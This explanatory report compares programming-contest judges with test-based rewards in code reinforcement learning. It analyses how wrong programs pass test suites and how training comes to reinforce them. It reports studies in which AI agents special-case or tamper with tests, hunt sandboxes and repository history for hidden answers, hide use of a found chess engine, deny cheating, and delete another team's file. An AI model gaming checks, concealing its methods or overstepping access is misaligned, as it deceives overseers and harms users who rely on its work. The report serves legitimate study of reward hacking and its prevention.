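# What programming-contest judging teaches about reward hacking in code reinforcement learning

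## How contest judges and code reinforcement learning score programs

In a programming contest, people write programs to solve stated problems, and an automated system called the judge decides, usually within seconds, whether each program is right. The judge runs the program on a fixed collection of inputs, the test suite, and checks the results without trying to follow the program's logic. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016) traces such systems back to Stanford in 1961. The two best-known contests both depend on them: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), first held in 1970, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which has run for secondary-school pupils since 1989.

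Companies now use the same arrangement to train language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) attempts a task and receives a number (the reward), and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. Tests take little compute and seemed hard to game. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks, including test cases for LeetCode problems, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". About a month later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company explained that it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved susceptible to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without accomplishing the task its designers wanted to measure.

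Tests can also be gamed, because every practical test suite accepts some wrong programs. Contest organisers have worked on this problem for decades, and people who train code models now face it too. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the danger comes when the policy outpaces its verifier.

### From upload to verdict

Wasik and colleagues divide judging into submission, assessment and scoring. At submission, the judge compiles the source code and rejects any program that does not compile with the verdict Compile Error. Compilation needs limits because a few recursive macro definitions can keep a compiler running for a very long time. The IOI (2026) contest rules limit compilation to ten seconds and 512 MiB of memory.

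Assessment takes the most computation. The judge restarts the program for each test, feeds it the input, and measures its running time and memory use. *How judging is done*, the help page of the widely used online judge Kattis, explains that the time limit applies to each test separately and gives an example with a two-second limit. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests stays within the limit. If it took 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds instead, it would fail with Time Limit Exceeded, even though its total time would be much lower. Kattis counts processor time, so spreading the work over several threads doesn't help a program meet the limit.

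If the program stops in time, the judge checks its exit status before its output. Under the *Judging Notes* of a 2025 Japanese regional contest, a C program that prints the right answer but returns a non-zero code therefore gets a run-time error. The same notes limit memory to 2 GB and output to 8 MB. If the program passes these checks, the judge looks at its answer. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) require an exact match, with leniency about spaces and line breaks but not about spelling, capitals or a forgotten debugging print. Where a problem has several right answers, a separate program called a checker decides whether the output is acceptable.

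A program is Accepted if and only if it passes every test; otherwise it usually gets the status of the first test it failed. Kattis stops at that first failure, so a contestant who gets Wrong Answer on the third test doesn't learn whether the program would have run out of time on the fourth. The IOI instead gives partial marks by dividing a task into subtasks, and a submission's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask.

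Kattis tells its users that an accepted program solved the problem "as far as we could tell", which is more accurate than ICPC's statement to its teams that "Accepted" means the submission "was correct!".

### One step of training

In code reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, takes the contestant's place. It receives one problem and writes several programs for it, each called a rollout. *X-Coder* (2026) uses 8 rollouts per problem, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained purely with reinforcement learning. The programs then go to a sandbox, which acts as the judge. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox that supports 36 programming languages, runs more than 1,000 executions at once, and isolates files and the network to protect against malicious code.

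Code reinforcement learning has to convert test results into a numerical reward. *RefineRL* (2026) gives the standard choice, which follows the ICPC rule and assigns 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A widely used way of learning from these numbers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Earlier practice trained a second large model to estimate how well the policy ought to do on each problem. GRPO drops that model and compares the rollouts with one another. If R_i is the reward of the i-th rollout in the group, its advantage is

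A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in that group. (*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out the standard deviation as the version that divides by the group size, and the figures below follow it.) Every token of a rollout, a token being a word or fragment of one, receives that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, and it clips the change so that one batch cannot move the policy very far.

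With rewards of 0 and 1 the arithmetic is short. If a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so a passing program gets √((1−p)/p) and a failing one gets −√(p/(1−p)). For a group of eight:

| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
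| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

The last row shows a known limitation. *RePO* (2025) points out that the advantage is zero when all rollouts earn the same reward, which happens most on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. The first row matters more here because it shows that training pushes harder towards a pass when passes are rarer.

Suppose two of the eight programs pass, but one of them is wrong in a way the tests miss. Both get +1.73. If one more test had caught the wrong program, it would have received −0.38 and the correct one +2.65. Without that test, training reinforces the wrong program instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the correct one about a third less.

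Some trainers prefer partial credit, as the IOI does. *X-Coder* gives a reward of −2 for code that does not compile, 0 for code that compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise 5 times the share of tests passed. *RefineRL* divides the number of tests passed before the first failure by the total and squares the result, so later tests count for more. Such schemes are meant to provide some signal even from problems nobody fully solves. It is less clear how much they help. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), a reward equal to the share of tests passed sped up early learning, but in the end it did only slightly better than the all-or-nothing reward when the model had one try per problem, and worse when it had many. The two rewards taught the model to solve nearly the same problems, differing on 97 training tasks.

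### The two ways a verdict can be wrong

A test suite sorts programs into accepted and rejected, and it can err in either direction. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts. A false negative is a correct program that it rejects. In *AetherCode* (2025), a ByteDance benchmark built from top-level contest problems, two rates measure how often a suite gets each kind of program right:

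- true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs
- true negative rate = wrong programs rejected / all wrong programs

*CodeContests+* (2025) attributes a low true positive rate mostly to faulty tests and a low true negative rate to tests that cover too little.

Precision measures how far an Accepted verdict can be trusted. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) defines it as the share of accepted programs that are correct. Unlike the two rates, it depends on what share of submissions are correct. For a test suite that accepts every correct program and rejects 90% of wrong ones, precision is about 91% if half of all submissions are correct, 53% if one in ten is, and 9% if one in a hundred is. A policy working on problems far above its level is in the last situation, where the GRPO formula also gives each pass its largest weight.

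Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so readers should check how each paper uses its terms. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) calls an accepted wrong program a "false negative" because the tests failed to detect a bug. This report uses "positive" to mean accepted, so it calls the same program a "false positive".

Measured rates also need scrutiny because they depend on how programs were labeled correct or wrong. *CodeHacker* (2026) takes its labels from an earlier judge's verdicts, so a new test that pushes the true positive rate below 100% may have exposed wrong programs that the old judge accepted. *AetherCode* reports true positive and true negative rates of 100% over more than 30,000 human-written solutions. That is a high standard, but the 67 experts who strengthened the tests targeted the same wrong solutions that were used to measure the rates, and each problem was guaranteed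 only 20 of them. A suite that accepts 5% of wrong programs would still reject all 20 randomly chosen ones more than a third of the time. The ByteDance team recognized the problem with small samples and also had experienced problem-setters audit the tests by hand.

### A wrong program that passes

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out completely. The task is to read three integers from 1 to 10 and say whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in any order. A correct program sorts the numbers and compares them with 5, 5, 7. The wrong program, modelled on a real submission to an online judge, adds them up and prints Yes if the total is 17.

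The existing suite has four tests: 5 7 7 (No), 5 5 7 (Yes), 5 6 7 (No) and 7 5 5 (Yes). The totals are 19, 17, 18 and 17, so the wrong program passes all four.

Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 75 add up to 17. Three of those are the arrangements of 5, 5 and 7, so the program is wrong on the other 72. A random test therefore misses the fault with probability 0.928, and n independent random tests all miss it with probability 0.928^n. That is about 74% for four tests, and it takes 62 tests to bring it below 1%. Yet the single input 5 4 8 exposes the fault, and anyone who has read the faulty line can find it in a moment. When a rival or a tool finds such an input for an accepted program, contestants call it a hack.

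Random testing does much worse on rarer faults. A program that prints No for every input is wrong on only 3 of the 1,000 inputs, and 62 random tests would miss it 83% of the time. The hand-picked suite catches it on the second test, though the *X-Coder* reward would still give it 2.5 out of 5 for passing two of the four tests. The suite catches this mistake but misses another, and the number of tests doesn't show which mistakes it will catch.

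In this toy case, a judge could run all 1,000 inputs, and a program that got every one right would be correct. Real contest problems have too many possible inputs for this. For example, there are 10^900,000 possible lists of 100,000 integers between one and a billion. If a test suite omits even one valid input, passing it doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the program could be wrong on only that input. Adding more tests reduces the room for undetected errors but doesn't eliminate it. A good suite can still catch the mistakes that programmers actually make.

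In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) ran further tests on 541,552 solutions that a judge had accepted for 939 problems. They found wrong programs among the accepted solutions to 43.4% of the problems, but the 3,440 bugs they found amount to fewer than one for every 150 solutions. Both figures are minimums, because their own tests were also finite and could have missed bugs.

### How a policy differs from a contestant

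Contest judges live with this error rate quite comfortably. Two differences between a contestant and a policy make it more troublesome in training.

One difference is the number of attempts. Contests penalize or cap them: ICPC adds 20 penalty minutes for each wrong submission to a problem the team eventually solves, and IOI rules allow 50 submissions per task, generally no more than one a minute. Even on an open practice site, people submit sparingly. Revilla, Manzoor and Liu (2008), in *Competitive Learning in Informatics*, counted 5,899,124 submissions from 63,351 users in the first ten years of the UVa Online Judge, or about 93 each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, which comes to 5.3 million, nearly as many as all those users together. The questions, which included mathematics and logic as well as code, were each used about 1.6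 times, so each got about 26 attempts on average, fewer than the 50 an IOI contestant may make. The policy's advantage is the total number of attempts, because a single learner makes them all and can reuse a trick it stumbles on in one problem when it attempts the next.

The other difference is that a verdict changes a policy automatically, whereas people can ignore it and often do. On the UVa judge, someone with five wrong answers in a row was four times likelier to get a sixth than to be accepted. A contestant whose wrong program is accepted gains an undeserved point and will probably never find out. In training, each verdict in a group with mixed results changes the model, so a wrong program that passes becomes more probable, along with whatever reasoning led to it. The IOI can also disqualify a contestant who works out the test data and writes a program to fit it. GRPO has no equivalent,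 because the only information it receives about such a program is its reward, R_i, which is 1.

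## Ways a program can pass without solving the task

A reward of 1 doesn't show how a program passed. A program can pass in four ways without solving the task, and the problem about 5, 5 and 7 is small enough to illustrate them all.

An honest bug is a mistake in a program written to solve the stated problem. The program that only checks whether the three numbers add up to 17 has such a bug but still passes all four tests.

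A special-casing program checks for the tested inputs and prints stored answers. Here it could print Yes for 5 5 7 and 7 5 5, and No for everything else, which would also pass all four tests.

An interfering program changes the evaluation instead of answering the question, so it need not contain anything about triples. It might alter the tests, tamper with the code that compares outputs, or make the judge falsely record a success.

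A copied answer comes from something left in the environment, such as a forgotten file or the later history of a code repository. It may well be correct on all 1,000 inputs.

The number of inputs a program fails on does not show whether it is special-casing or honest. The special-casing program fails on only one input, 5 7 5, while the honest one fails on 72, and 62 random tests would miss that single failure 94% of the time. One good extra test is not enough either, because 5 7 5 exposes the special-casing program but not the one that adds, and 5 4 8 does the reverse.

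The four differ in where the passing result comes from: a method for the problem, knowledge of the tests, a change to the judge, or somebody else's solution. A reader can usually see special-casing or interference in the submitted code. A copied answer looks like any other correct program, so a reader needs a record of the run to detect it.

An agent can also combine these kinds of hack. For example, one that finds a file of expected outputs and builds a lookup table from it has both copied and special-cased. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, assembled 517 simulated coding sessions, about half of them containing hacks. About 39% of the sessions showed more than one type of hack, and the most common pairing was changing tests and targeting particular tests. Their list of 54 types goes well beyond passing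 tests and includes flooding the code with comments to make it look better.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a program checks whether a number is prime using the Miller–Rabin test, a fast method, with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. Up to ten billion, its only error is 3,215,031,751, which it wrongly identifies as prime although it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351. If the problem statement limits inputs to a billion, the program is correct. If the limit is ten billion, the program contains an honest mistake that random testing has almost no chance of finding. Because a contest statement fixes the valid inputs, there is no separate category for programs that are "right on all realistic inputs". Bug reports in code repositories rarely specify the valid inputs, so people can reasonably disagree about which ones matter.

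A contestant might also know about the exception and submit anyway, betting that the organisers missed it. The code would be the same as if the contestant had never heard of the exception. Whether the bet counts as hacking depends on the definition.

Slow programs raise a similar difficulty. A simple quicksort that always splits the list around its first element needs about 2 million comparisons to sort 100,000 numbers in random order. If the numbers are already sorted, it needs about 5 billion, though its output is still correct. In a contest, the time limit is part of the task, so tests that don't include a sorted list accept a wrong program. When a training task states no time limit, it is harder to say what is wrong with the program.

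The partial fix is the most awkward of the three. Suppose a user reports that a date parser rejects 29 February 2020 and 29 February 2024. One patch accepts only those two dates. Another accepts 29 February in every year divisible by four, so it wrongly accepts 29 February 2100. A correct patch also handles century years. If the hidden tests contain only the two reported dates, all of these patches pass.

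The bug in the divide-by-four patch is an honest mistake. The two-date patch is special-casing, even if the model never saw the tests, because it handles the reported examples without fixing what makes them fail. Testing both patches on 2028 distinguishes them. But sometimes the examples are the whole task. If a report asks for a missing entry for one image format, a patch that adds only that entry is complete.

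### What counts as reward hacking

People disagree about whether an honest bug that earns a reward is reward hacking. Under the broad usage, the answer depends on the results. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, which does not depend on intent: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

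For a test suite, the proxy reward is passing the tests and the true reward is being correct. The standard is strict, because a single wrong program that the suite accepts is enough to make the suite hackable. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 90% of the time and fails the tests otherwise, so it scores 0.9 on both measures. If it switches to always submitting the same wrong program that the suite accepts, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 0.

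The formal definition of reward hacking compares policies, not individual programs, so it doesn't quite support calling every rewarded wrong program a reward hack, as some people do. Suppose training raises the share of accepted programs from 40% to 65%, and the share of correct ones from 30% to 35%. The model has become better at the task, even though wrong programs that pass have tripled from 10% of attempts to 30%.

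In the narrow usage, only active exploitation counts as reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task set-up. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, which METR takes as a sign that they knew what users wanted. A forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, contrasts this with older systems, which mostly found their hacks through random exploration. Under the narrow usage, an accidental pass is an ordinary verifier error, sometimes called a "natural false positive".

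The narrow view, that reward hacking requires intent, fits everyday language better. Nobody would accuse all the programmers whose accepted bugs Liu, Han and colleagues uncovered of hacking. But the broad view fits training better, because GRPO reinforces a wrong program that passes by luck just as it reinforces a deliberate exploit. A model can therefore learn to repeat an accidental error without ever reasoning about its tests. *The Verification Horizon* also fits the broad view, since its concern that policies outpace their verifiers doesn't depend on intent.

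Intent is also hard to establish. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program and was told that the game would evaluate "your ability". In all 20 games, the model used a chess engine it found in its environment, and it never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang changed the wording to "your own reasoning", the model used an engine in only 1 of 10 games and lost the other nine. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long replied that users need to know beforehand that a model will do what they meant, and cannot try every phrasing to see which one works. Long's objection seems more important for training, because the reward reinforces the behavior whatever the model understood.

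A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it meant to cheat, because a model can do something deliberately without regarding it as cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from nearby metadata, or tamper with evaluation. The models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the hacking episodes, which Thaman interprets as a sign that they often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

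The UK's AI Security Institute uses a definition that avoids the problem. In its cybersecurity tests, a model cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal, and the institute does not infer a human-like intention to deceive (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Anyone with a log of the run can apply that rule. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests, or 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, 7.8%. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

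### Counting hacks and preventing them

Under the broad definition, an evaluator rechecks accepted programs with a better judge than the one that gave the reward, such as a larger test set or an expert reader, and counts those that fail. This doesn't require guessing at motives, but the resulting rate depends on how good the second judge is and doesn't include correct answers that were copied.

Under the narrow definition, someone has to examine what the model did. Deshpande and colleagues asked three software engineers to judge whether sessions contained a hack. The engineers' agreement was 0.776, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves real disagreement. GPT-5.2 did best of the language models tested in January 2026, with a detection score of 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie*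 that a language model detects clear cases more easily.

Another approach is to build tasks that no program can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2026) uses tests that contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by departing from it. This makes cheating easy to count, but the rate on these tasks is weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on solvable ones.

The definitions also point to different remedies. Better tests are the natural remedy for wrong programs that pass by accident. The remedies for exploitation are to restrict what the program or agent can reach, state the rules clearly, or train against the behaviour. Restricting access can work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate from roughly 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

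Training against exploitation is riskier. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalising the hacks that an automated monitor detects may teach the model hacks that the monitor can't detect. Its alternative is to confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and remove them after training. This also prevented some hacks that the monitors had missed, although the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

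Contest practices were designed mainly for honest bugs, and it shows in how far each one reaches.

| Contest practice | Honest bug | Special-casing | Interference | Copied correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validators, which reject invalid test inputs | Indirectly, by keeping the tests sound | Indirectly | No | No |
| Checkers, which judge outputs when several are allowed | Yes, if they check the full requirement | Only on inputs the program doesn't recognise | No | No |
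| Time limits | Only slow programs | No | No | No |
| Hacking phases, in which rivals look for breaking inputs | Yes | Yes | Not by new inputs alone | No |
| Deliberately wrong solutions, used to try out the tests | Yes, for similar mistakes | Only if the resulting tests stay secret | No | No |
| Hidden tests | Yes, if they cover the fault | Yes | Only if the program can't reach the judge | No |
| Separation of program and judge | No | Helps to keep tests secret | Yes | Only if it also removes the answer |

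New inputs help against both kinds of program in the left-hand half of the table because those programs still compute their output from the input and get it wrong on some inputs. New inputs don't help once a program controls the verdict. A copied correct answer is harder to catch because there is no wrong output to find, so in test-suite terms it isn't a false positive. It is reward hacking only because the task was meant to measure and teach the ability to produce the solution.

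Contests deal with copying mostly by setting new problems, isolating contestants and disqualifying those who copy. Trainers who build tasks from public repositories start at a disadvantage, because the solution to each task already exists and cloning a repository normally copies its history too.

### What frontier models do now

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (November 2026) looked for attempts to copy answers in an environment that contained no answers. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed the later history from each repository, and let the agents read the code but not change it. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

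Gui sorted the attempts by how far they went beyond ordinary engineering. In the mildest, the model looked for later versions of the code through normal version control. In more serious ones, it searched the repository's internal storage for deleted material, and in the most serious, it left the repository to search the rest of the machine or probe the sandbox's boundaries. Gui counted routine browsing of a project's history as honest work, along with reproducing a fix remembered from training. The second exemption is generous, because a model learns no more about debugging by remembering an answer than by finding one on disk.

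Nearly every model tried to find the answer on some tasks, and 18 of the 20 tasks had at least one flagged action. More models tended to look for the answer on harder tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files, then searched several places for it. In another, a GLM model remembered that a fix existed, tried and failed to download it, then worked out a solution from the code. Models differed greatly. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash tried to find the answer on nine. Kimi K2.7 Code had one flagged action, a query about installed packages on a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only for the same kind of query across all 20 tasks.

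These results show that removing the answer does not stop models from looking for it. They are weaker evidence of deliberate cheating, because Gui describes instructions that assign a role, encourage tool use and turn on a read-only mode, but mentions no rule against looking for an existing fix, which a working engineer would often be right to do. The results also record which kinds of attempt occurred over three runs, so they don't give a rate per run. Gui's explanation, that models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, is plausible, but Gui trained no models and so could not test it.

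The study also left out OpenAI's models, for technical reasons. The AI safety company Gray Swan includes them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

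*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, against 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank it against models with similar scores but narrow enough to separate it from those with the highest scores.

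The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on this benchmark, but it covers much more than tests. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using, which has little to do with whether a program passes tests it should fail. The average cheating rate on ordinary tasks may also be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. GRPO also gives a pass the most weight on hard tasks.

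Instructions also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Some may have mistaken the tests for the specification, as Hoang's chess result would suggest. Even so, the instruction is a fair description of what code reinforcement learning rewards. Seeing an accepted cheat raised the rate to 94%. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, where 70% of the agents who had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

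## Test adequacy, coverage and mutation analysis

A test suite's true negative rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects, so measuring it requires a collection of wrong programs. A new problem has none, and an old one has only the mistakes people happened to submit. Software testers avoid needing such a collection by using adequacy criteria, which are measures computed from the tests and a single program. The most common are coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run, and mutation score, which is the share of small deliberate faults the tests detect.

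### Coverage and mutants

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests make its condition both true and false. Both take little computation, but neither measures whether the tests reveal faults. A test that runs a faulty line and still gets the right answer raises coverage as much as one that exposes the fault.

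Mutation analysis is more demanding than coverage. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing < with <= or + with −. The tests kill a mutant if its output differs from the original program's on at least one test.

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants generated − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original program on every input, so no test can kill it. No algorithm can find all such mutants, because program equivalence is undecidable. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. Many researchers calculate the mutation score as the percentage of all mutants killed, including equivalent ones. If a fifth of the mutants are equivalent, a perfect test suite scores 80%.

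Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017) warn in their survey *Mutation Testing Advances* that redundant mutants, which die whenever some other mutant dies, inflate the mutation score and make it hard to interpret. Google's engineers generate only one mutant per line. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) supports that choice with company data showing that tests that kill one mutant in a line will most likely kill all the others in that line.

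A standard contest task shows how the measures come apart. Given a list of n integers, print the largest sum of any unbroken block of at least one number. A well-known solution goes through the list once:

```
cur = a[0]
best = a[0]
for i = 1 to n-1:
    if cur < 0:
        cur = 0
    cur = cur + a[i]
    if cur > best:
        best = cur
print best
```

Consider the single test 2 −3 4 1, whose answer is 5. It runs every line, and each condition comes out both true and false along the way, so line and branch coverage are already 100%. Here are four mutants, with their outputs on that test and on a second one:

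| Change | Output on 2 −3 4 1 (correct: 5) | Output on −3 −1 (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| best starts at 0 instead of a[0] | 5 | 0 |
| cur < 0 becomes cur > 0 | 2 | −3 |
| the loop starts at 2 instead of 1 | 7 | −3 |
| cur > best becomes cur >= best | 5 | −1 |

The last mutant is equivalent, since replacing the best sum with an equal one changes nothing. The first test kills two of the other three, for a mutation score of 67%. The first mutant survives because it fails only when every number is negative. The second test kills it and brings the score to 100%.

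Suppose a contestant believes that the best block never contains a negative number. The contestant's program adds up each run of non-negative numbers and prints the largest total, or the largest number if all are negative. It prints 5 and −1 on the two tests, so the judge accepts it. On 5 −1 5 it prints 5, but the correct answer is 9, the sum of the whole list. A real tool would generate more mutants and so require more tests, but those tests may not catch the error. For instance, the tests 2 3 and 5 −1 kill mutants that start from the wrong element of the list, but the contestant's program passes both.

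### Two assumptions about programmers

Mutation analysis relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults resemble small changes to a correct one. The coupling effect is the idea that tests which catch small faults will also catch larger ones. The contestant above breaks the first assumption by using a different method, and the second assumption then fails for the two tests.

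Neither assumption is safe for code that a model writes during reinforcement learning. The first seems plausible for honest mistakes on problems within the model's reach, because models learned to program from human code. It is less plausible for problems far above the model's level, where the model may not have found the right method.

Special-casing violates both assumptions. A program that looks up stored answers has almost nothing in common with a correct solution, and even a suite with a mutation score of 100% accepts every lookup table built from its own tests. The score measures how well the tests distinguish programs written without knowledge of those tests, so a high score offers no protection against special-casing once the policy can see or infer them.

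### Half a million accepted solutions

*Who Judges the Judge*, which found wrong programs among the accepted solutions to 43.4% of 939 problems, also checked these measures against real mistakes. The solutions, mostly from 2016 to 2021, came from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. In *TrickyBugs*, a paper on the dataset that grew out of the study, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) explain how they found the mistakes.

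For each problem, the researchers wrote a script that generated 100 random inputs, choosing values uniformly within the limits in the problem statement. They ran all the accepted programs for the problem on each input and took the most common output as correct. Any program that printed something else counted as a false positive. The method needs problems with only one right answer per input, so they dropped 48 problems and kept 891.

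A majority vote gives the wrong output if most accepted programs share a mistake, but most of these votes were nearly unanimous. For 80.0% to 89.7% of the inputs that exposed bugs, depending on the programming language, more than 95% of the programs agreed, and the researchers checked the remaining inputs by hand. A mistake shared by every accepted program would still go undetected, because the programs would not disagree.

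The first count was 3,440 wrong programs. Liu and colleagues later removed some C++ programs with uninitialised variables, because these did not quite fit their definition of a wrong program that passes. The released dataset has 3,043 programs from 324 of the original 939 problems, or about 35%, so 43.4% is probably somewhat high as an estimate of the share of problems that accepted a program with a genuine logical fault. The affected problems had 28.2 original tests on average, so they were not short of tests. The search found no new affected problems after about 15 random inputs, and no new wrong programs after about 95. This plateau shows the limit of uniform random sampling, and inputs with a special structure might expose more.

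How good did the original tests look by the usual measures? According to *Who Judges the Judge*, they had:

- perfect line coverage for 88.2% of the false positives
- perfect branch coverage for 78.9%
- a perfect mutation score for 32.5%

Coverage fares badly because it counts only code that exists. If a programmer forgets a case, the program has no line for it, so the tests can reach full coverage without checking that case. The program that accepts any three numbers adding up to 17, for example, has only one condition to cover. Mutation analysis has a related weakness when the starting program is wrong. Killing all its mutants shows that the tests closely check for the program's existing behaviour, even where that behaviour is wrong.

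These percentages show that a perfect score doesn't prove a program correct. They don't show that the scores are useless, because they describe only false positives. Line coverage would carry no information about correctness if it were also perfect for 88% of the correct programs, and a little if it were perfect for 99%. Still, a problem setter who insisted on a perfect mutation score would have had a reason to add tests for 67.5% of these wrong programs, compared with 11.8% for perfect line coverage. Some of those reasons would have been spurious, since an unnoticed equivalent mutant also prevents a perfect score.

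### Wrong solutions written on purpose

Contest organisers seldom mention mutation scores. They write whole programs that ought to fail, then check that the tests reject them.

*Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) gives the ICPC version of this practice. Judges who want to rule out a straightforward but slow method must write it themselves, and even a cleverly coded version must fail the tests. According to the guidelines, such solutions are sometimes surprisingly good. A slow exhaustive search can also confirm the intended solution's answers on smaller tests, because it is easy to get right. The guidelines advise judges to review after the contest whether they accepted any programs they should have rejected.

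Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for sharing contest problems, lets a computer check this practice. The problem setter sorts example programs into folders named after the verdict each should receive. A program in the "wrong_answer" folder must print a wrong answer on at least one test, one in "time_limit_exceeded" must run too slowly on at least one, and one in "run_time_error" must crash. In this older version, a wrong-answer program must also never crash or run too slowly. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a later draft, drops that condition and adds a "rejected" folder for programs that may fail for any reason. Kattis' verifyproblem tool runs a complete check on a package.

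Requiring a particular verdict is stricter than requiring only a rejection. If a program uses a faulty method and is also slow, a large test may reject it for being slow while no test exposes the faulty method. A faster program with the same fault would then pass. However, the specification leaves a large gap because the only example program it requires is a correct one, so a package with no wrong solutions can still be valid.

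Codeforces, a large contest website, has a similar arrangement. Its problem-preparation system, Polygon, stores model solutions "including correct and wittingly incorrect", according to the system's own description, quoted in *What is Polygon*. In a Codeforces discussion started by mazihang2022, someone who sets problems for a university club describes writing tests against slow solutions and against wrong greedy methods, which take the best-looking option at each step. The setter also covers small cases exhaustively and consults a list of common mistakes, such as missed boundaries in binary search. Another commenter recommends what amounts to mutation analysis by hand, adding bugs to a reference solution to make sure the tests catch them.

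For the block-sum task, a setter might write the program that never crosses a negative number and would find that the two tests accept it. The setter might also write a program that tries every block. This program is correct, but 100,000 numbers contain about 5 billion blocks, so it is far too slow, and only a large test will reject it. A tool that changes one symbol at a time in the fast solution is very unlikely to produce either program.

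Stronger tests can still miss slow programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) created new tests by mutating existing inputs rather than programs, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output. This cut the estimated false positive rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%, but the tests for a significant number of problems still accepted correct but slow solutions.

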